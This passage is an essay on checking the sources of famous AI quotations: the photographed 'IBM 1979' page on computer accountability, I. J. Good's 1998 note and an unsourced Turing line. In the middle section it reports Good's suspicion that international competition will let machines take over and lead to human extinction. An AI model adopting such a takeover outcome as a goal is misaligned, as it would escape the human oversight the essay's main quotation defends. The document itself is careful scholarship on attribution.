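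@bumblebike had already said in December 2021 that the flood happened in 2019 and took most of their belongings. They had asked about the page at an online meeting of a retirees' club the week before, but almost nobody of the right age was left. Willison also links to a post in which @bumblebike says the page came from internal training in 1979.

Werdmuller (2024), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, quotes Wareing's reply and adds that the "original source" had confirmed it a few years before. Wareing doesn't claim to have seen the page, and he was probably repeating what @bumblebike had said, so the story still depends on one person.

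### Is the page genuine?

It probably is. Mirrored text shows faintly through the paper in the photograph, and readers of the technology forum Hacker News transcribed some of it in *A computer can never be held accountable* (2025), a discussion from the same day as Willison's post. Under the heading "The computer mandate", the text lists a computer's authority as whatever "the social environment within which it operates" grants it, its responsibility as doing what the programmer has directed, and its accountability as "none whatsoever". Other lines describe the trouble with a mandate that has too little authority or too little responsibility.

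A hoaxer who wanted a good slogan would have had little reason to write a second page of management theory and make it almost unreadable. A hoaxer also had less to gain in 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT made AI at work a common topic.

The transcribed text doesn't include IBM's name or a year. The photograph is good evidence that somebody printed this document, but only @bumblebike's statement connects it with IBM. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion wrote that people had tried to work out whether it was a memo, a set of presentation cards or something else, but had not reached a conclusion.

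Campbell's failed search is weak evidence against the page. In the failed-search formula, *c* was low because he had no title or course name to search for, and a branch office may never have sent him a copy. O'Toole did find at least one other IBM line, the motto, in a text from 1968.

A second copy, perhaps kept by someone who took the same course, would settle the matter. "The computer mandate" is now a better search phrase than the famous sentence, which so many people have copied from the photograph. Few people have repeated the hidden text, so a scanned document that contains both passages and dates from before 2017 would almost certainly be independent of the Twitter post.

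### Does it date from 1979?

There is less evidence for the year than for the page. If Wareing is right that the papers belonged to @bumblebike's father, @bumblebike may not have attended the training. The year could have come from a cover sheet, another document in the same folder, or a family member's memory. A cover sheet would be good evidence, but nobody has published one.

Some writers date the slogan less precisely. Werdmuller gives "circa 1979", while Davies (2025), in *Beyond Accountability?*, gives "the late 1970s" and says the slogan is hard to track down. Their caution is sensible, but they add no support for the date because they have no evidence beyond what @bumblebike provided.

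### Was it IBM policy?

Even a genuine page from a 1979 IBM course might contain only the instructor's opinion rather than company policy. According to a note in IBM's *Thirty Years of Management Briefings* (1988), managers should look for current policy in the *Manager's Manual* and the *Business Conduct Guidelines*. Anyone who wants to show that IBM banned computers from making management decisions should look for editions of those two documents from about 1979.

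The briefings themselves are also worth searching. The editors removed a few because policy had changed, but they describe the removed ones as nearly two decades old, so a briefing from 1979 should still be in the collection.

The rest of the hidden text reads more like a lecture than a rulebook. Readers have also transcribed a list headed "Some travesties", which includes "computer as manager", "salesman as laundryman" and "computer as God". An instructor could have written that for one class without head office approval.

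IBM's website now quotes the line, which makes it look as if the company has confirmed it. Bonderud (2025) put it at the top of *AI decision-making*, an article published on 31 January, and credited it to "IBM Training Manual, 1979". He gives no title, page number or archive reference. Since IBM's archivist could not find the document, Bonderud most likely took the quotation from the internet.

He also doesn't treat the sentence as a company rule. He asks whether AI should make management decisions, answers "Maybe", and concludes that there is "no hard-and-fast line". If the sentence had once been an IBM rule, an article on IBM's website that opened with it would probably mention when the company dropped the rule.

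A Hacker News reader linked to an IBM post, *The computer as an advisor, not a decision-maker* (2013), as related. It presents the idea as the vision of one engineer, John Cohn, who held the company's highest technical honour. The post shows that someone senior at IBM held a similar view 34 years after the page's supposed date, but it doesn't show what the company required in 1979.

### From a page to a manual

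Willison called the document a "page from an internal IBM training". Two weeks later, another blog post, *A computer can never be held accountable* (2025), reported that Willison had "tracked it down to a training manual from 1979". Willison had not traced it, and his post explains why nobody could.

People have called the same sheet of paper a page, a slide, a presentation, a manual and a memo. "Manual" strengthens the attribution most, because a manual sounds like something a company approves and prints in quantity. "Page" is the safest word, because the photograph shows a page.

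The photograph also makes the wording easy to check, but people still get it wrong. Williamson (2025), in *Machines Know But Don't Care*, misquotes the line, printing in quotation marks a sentence that starts "No computer should ever be given the power" and ends "because it has no accountability". This version drops the word "never" from the claim about accountability, so a reader could think the author was describing the computers of the day and allowing that later ones might be different.

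Williamson calls the document both a manual and a memo, and says that IBM's engineers wrote it "out of respect for humanity". Nobody knows who wrote it, whether they were engineers, or why they wrote it.

*On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025), a paper about using language models to test computer security, makes a smaller change. It drops "held", so a computer can never "be accountable", and credits the line to "a 1970's IBM manual". The missing word hardly changes the meaning. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, defines an agent as accountable to a group of people if they can ask it about its actions, discuss the answers with it and punish it, which is nearly the same as being held accountable.

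*Denial of Judgment and Responsibility* includes the image, but the written description beside it has "responsible" where the page has "accountable". The two words often mean the same in ordinary speech, but in the hidden text the computer has a responsibility to do what the programmer directed and no accountability. If the transcription is right, changing the word to "responsible" contradicts the document. A blind reader who relies on the description would get only the altered version.

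The status of the IBM line is therefore "unsourced", although a checker can compare the wording with the photograph.

### Good's note of 1998

I. J. Good opened his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. The evidence that he later changed his mind comes from a document that Barrat quotes in his book.

Barrat visited Good's home town in Virginia after Good's death and talked to Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for about thirty years. She told him that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, but said she would have to look through his papers before she could explain. On Barrat's last day there, she remembered that the IEEE Computer Society had given Good, then 82, its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998 and had asked him for a biography as part of his acceptance speech. He submitted one, but nobody read it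 aloud at the ceremony. Pendleton gave Barrat a copy.

Good wrote the biography in the third person. He repeated his old opening sentence, then said that "he now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and compared people to lemmings.

This is much better evidence than Darrach's report of what Minsky told him, because Barrat was copying from a document and explains who gave it to him and why it existed. Pendleton had also mentioned the change of mind before she found the paper. But readers know about both her memory and the paper only through Barrat, who was pleased by the discovery because he also expected the intelligence explosion to end badly. That is a reason to want a second copy, though not to suspect him of altering anything.

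A copy of the biography may well exist. Barrat thinks probably only Pendleton knew about it, but Good had submitted it for the award, so the IEEE Computer Society should have received it. The society's award files are the first place to look, followed by Good's own papers. A copy from either would confirm the wording and show what Barrat replaced with an ellipsis.

Until then, a writer can quote the note as Barrat printed it but should keep the word "suspects", because Good did not say he was sure. The third person can mislead readers, because "He thinks we are lemmings" looks like somebody else's summary, but on Barrat's account Good wrote it about himself.

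Writers should also not make the substitution for him. Putting "extinction" into the old sentence makes the extinction of man depend on the early construction of the machine. Good never wrote that sentence. Read literally, it means that people can't die out unless they build the machine soon, whereas Good seems to have feared that building it would kill them.

According to the note, Good "said also" that people would probably build the "deus ex machina" in their own image. The past tense suggests that he was repeating an earlier remark, so 1998 may be the wrong year for it.

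### Lines with only a name attached

Quotewise and the University of St Andrews page credit Turing with saying that a computer "would deserve to be called intelligent" if it could deceive a human into thinking it was human. Neither gives a source, and no photograph or witness supports the attribution. The line resembles the test he proposed in a 1950 paper, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, so it may have started as someone's summary of that paper. The resemblance also makes the line easy to accept without checking.

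A check should begin by searching the 1950 paper and the texts of his radio talks for "deserve to be called". A letter or a contemporary report of a lecture could also settle the question. The line should stay marked "unsourced" as long as neither collection gives a document.

Unsourced lines often appear together. In the Hacker News discussion of the IBM page, one commenter quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener as saying that people want from a calculator "a box into which they may place their responsibility" for acting on its results. The commenter didn't say which work the line comes from, but went on to praise Wiener's book *God & Golem, Inc.*, so a reader may assume that it is the source. The book is a sensible place to start looking, but it can't be cited as the source until someone finds the line in it.

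### Does the source matter if the idea is right?

Someone who learns that the IBM page has no surviving original might reply that it makes no difference, because the warning is sound. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. People repeat the line because of the idea in it.
2. Whether an idea is true doesn't depend on who had it.
3. Readers can judge this idea by its reasons.
4. Therefore the source doesn't matter.

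The second premise is correct, and the third is reasonable here because the line contains an argument of its own. Its stated premise is that a computer can't be held accountable, its unstated premise is that only someone who can be held accountable should make management decisions, and its conclusion is that computers should not make them. People can dispute both of these premises without knowing anything about IBM.

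Kun doubts the word "never". He says that today's AI is not accountable "in too many cases", and his chapter looks for ways to change that. The blog post *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* goes further, arguing that people who use the line mean that nobody can socially punish a computer. Punishment, it says, is only a means to an end. To show how much more people demand of software, it imagines a company that finds a few of its 20 million employees giving terrible advice and promises to kill and replace all of them. No one would accept that treatment of staff, but companies can replace a faulty program everywhere at once.

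The example shows that people can correct a computer very thoroughly, but Kun's definition also requires that the computer can answer for what it did, which the example doesn't show. A defender of the IBM line could therefore accept the example and still hold that the computer is not accountable.

The unstated premise is easier to attack. A Hacker News commenter argued that a manager who hands a decision to an AI has made the decision by trusting the AI, and should be just as responsible for it. If so, a computer can make the decision while a person remains accountable. Another commenter replied that companies would then hire people to approve whatever the AI decided and take the blame. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, said that sharing accountability across a whole organisation often leaves no one accountable.

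These objections justify a narrower rule than the one on the 1979 page. A computer might safely make some management decisions if a named person had the power and time to overrule it and would really suffer for its mistakes. Whether that is right doesn't depend on who printed the page, so the argument for ignoring the source works when the writer only wants to discuss the idea.

The argument usually fails at its first premise. *Denial of Judgment and Responsibility* comments, "IBM understood the issue and the stakes in 1979!" This claim would be false if the page came from another company, if it dated from 1990, or if one instructor had written it as a joke.

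A writer can test how much the source matters by deleting "IBM" and "1979" and rereading the passage. In most articles the passage becomes noticeably weaker, because a warning against relying too much on computers is more credible from a company that sold them. The passage is therefore using the line as testimony from IBM.

Even if someone confirmed the 1979 date, IBM would not have been the first to give the general warning. Fortune's *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (2024) recalls that the magazine's writer Burck told businesses in 1964 that nothing would leave a company "more vulnerable to smart competitors" than to "abdicate responsibility" to the judgement of machines. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in a 1976 book that computers should never make important decisions, because they would always lack compassion and wisdom.

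Burck's reason was competition and Weizenbaum's was human judgement, so the IBM page could still be an early example of the argument from accountability, but that claim would need a firm date for the page.

Good's note would be unremarkable without a reliable link to him. Many people have said that competition between countries will stop anyone from controlling advanced AI. The note is interesting because Good, who once thought survival depended on the machine, came to suspect the opposite.

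### How to cite them fairly

An unsourced line can still appear in an article if the writer claims no more than the evidence supports.

| What the writer wants to do | Fair wording |
|---|---|
| Discuss the idea in the IBM line | "Should a computer make management decisions if nobody can hold it accountable?" No source is needed |
| Quote the IBM page | "A page that a Twitter user posted in 2017, and dated to IBM training in 1979, reads …" |
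| Say what IBM's policy was | Nothing yet, because no policy document with the rule has been found |
| Report Good's change of mind | "In a 1998 biographical note quoted by James Barrat, Good wrote that he 'now suspects' …" |
| Use the Turing line | "A saying often credited to Turing, though without a source, is that …" |

The doubt should come before the quotation, because the next writer may well cut whatever follows it.
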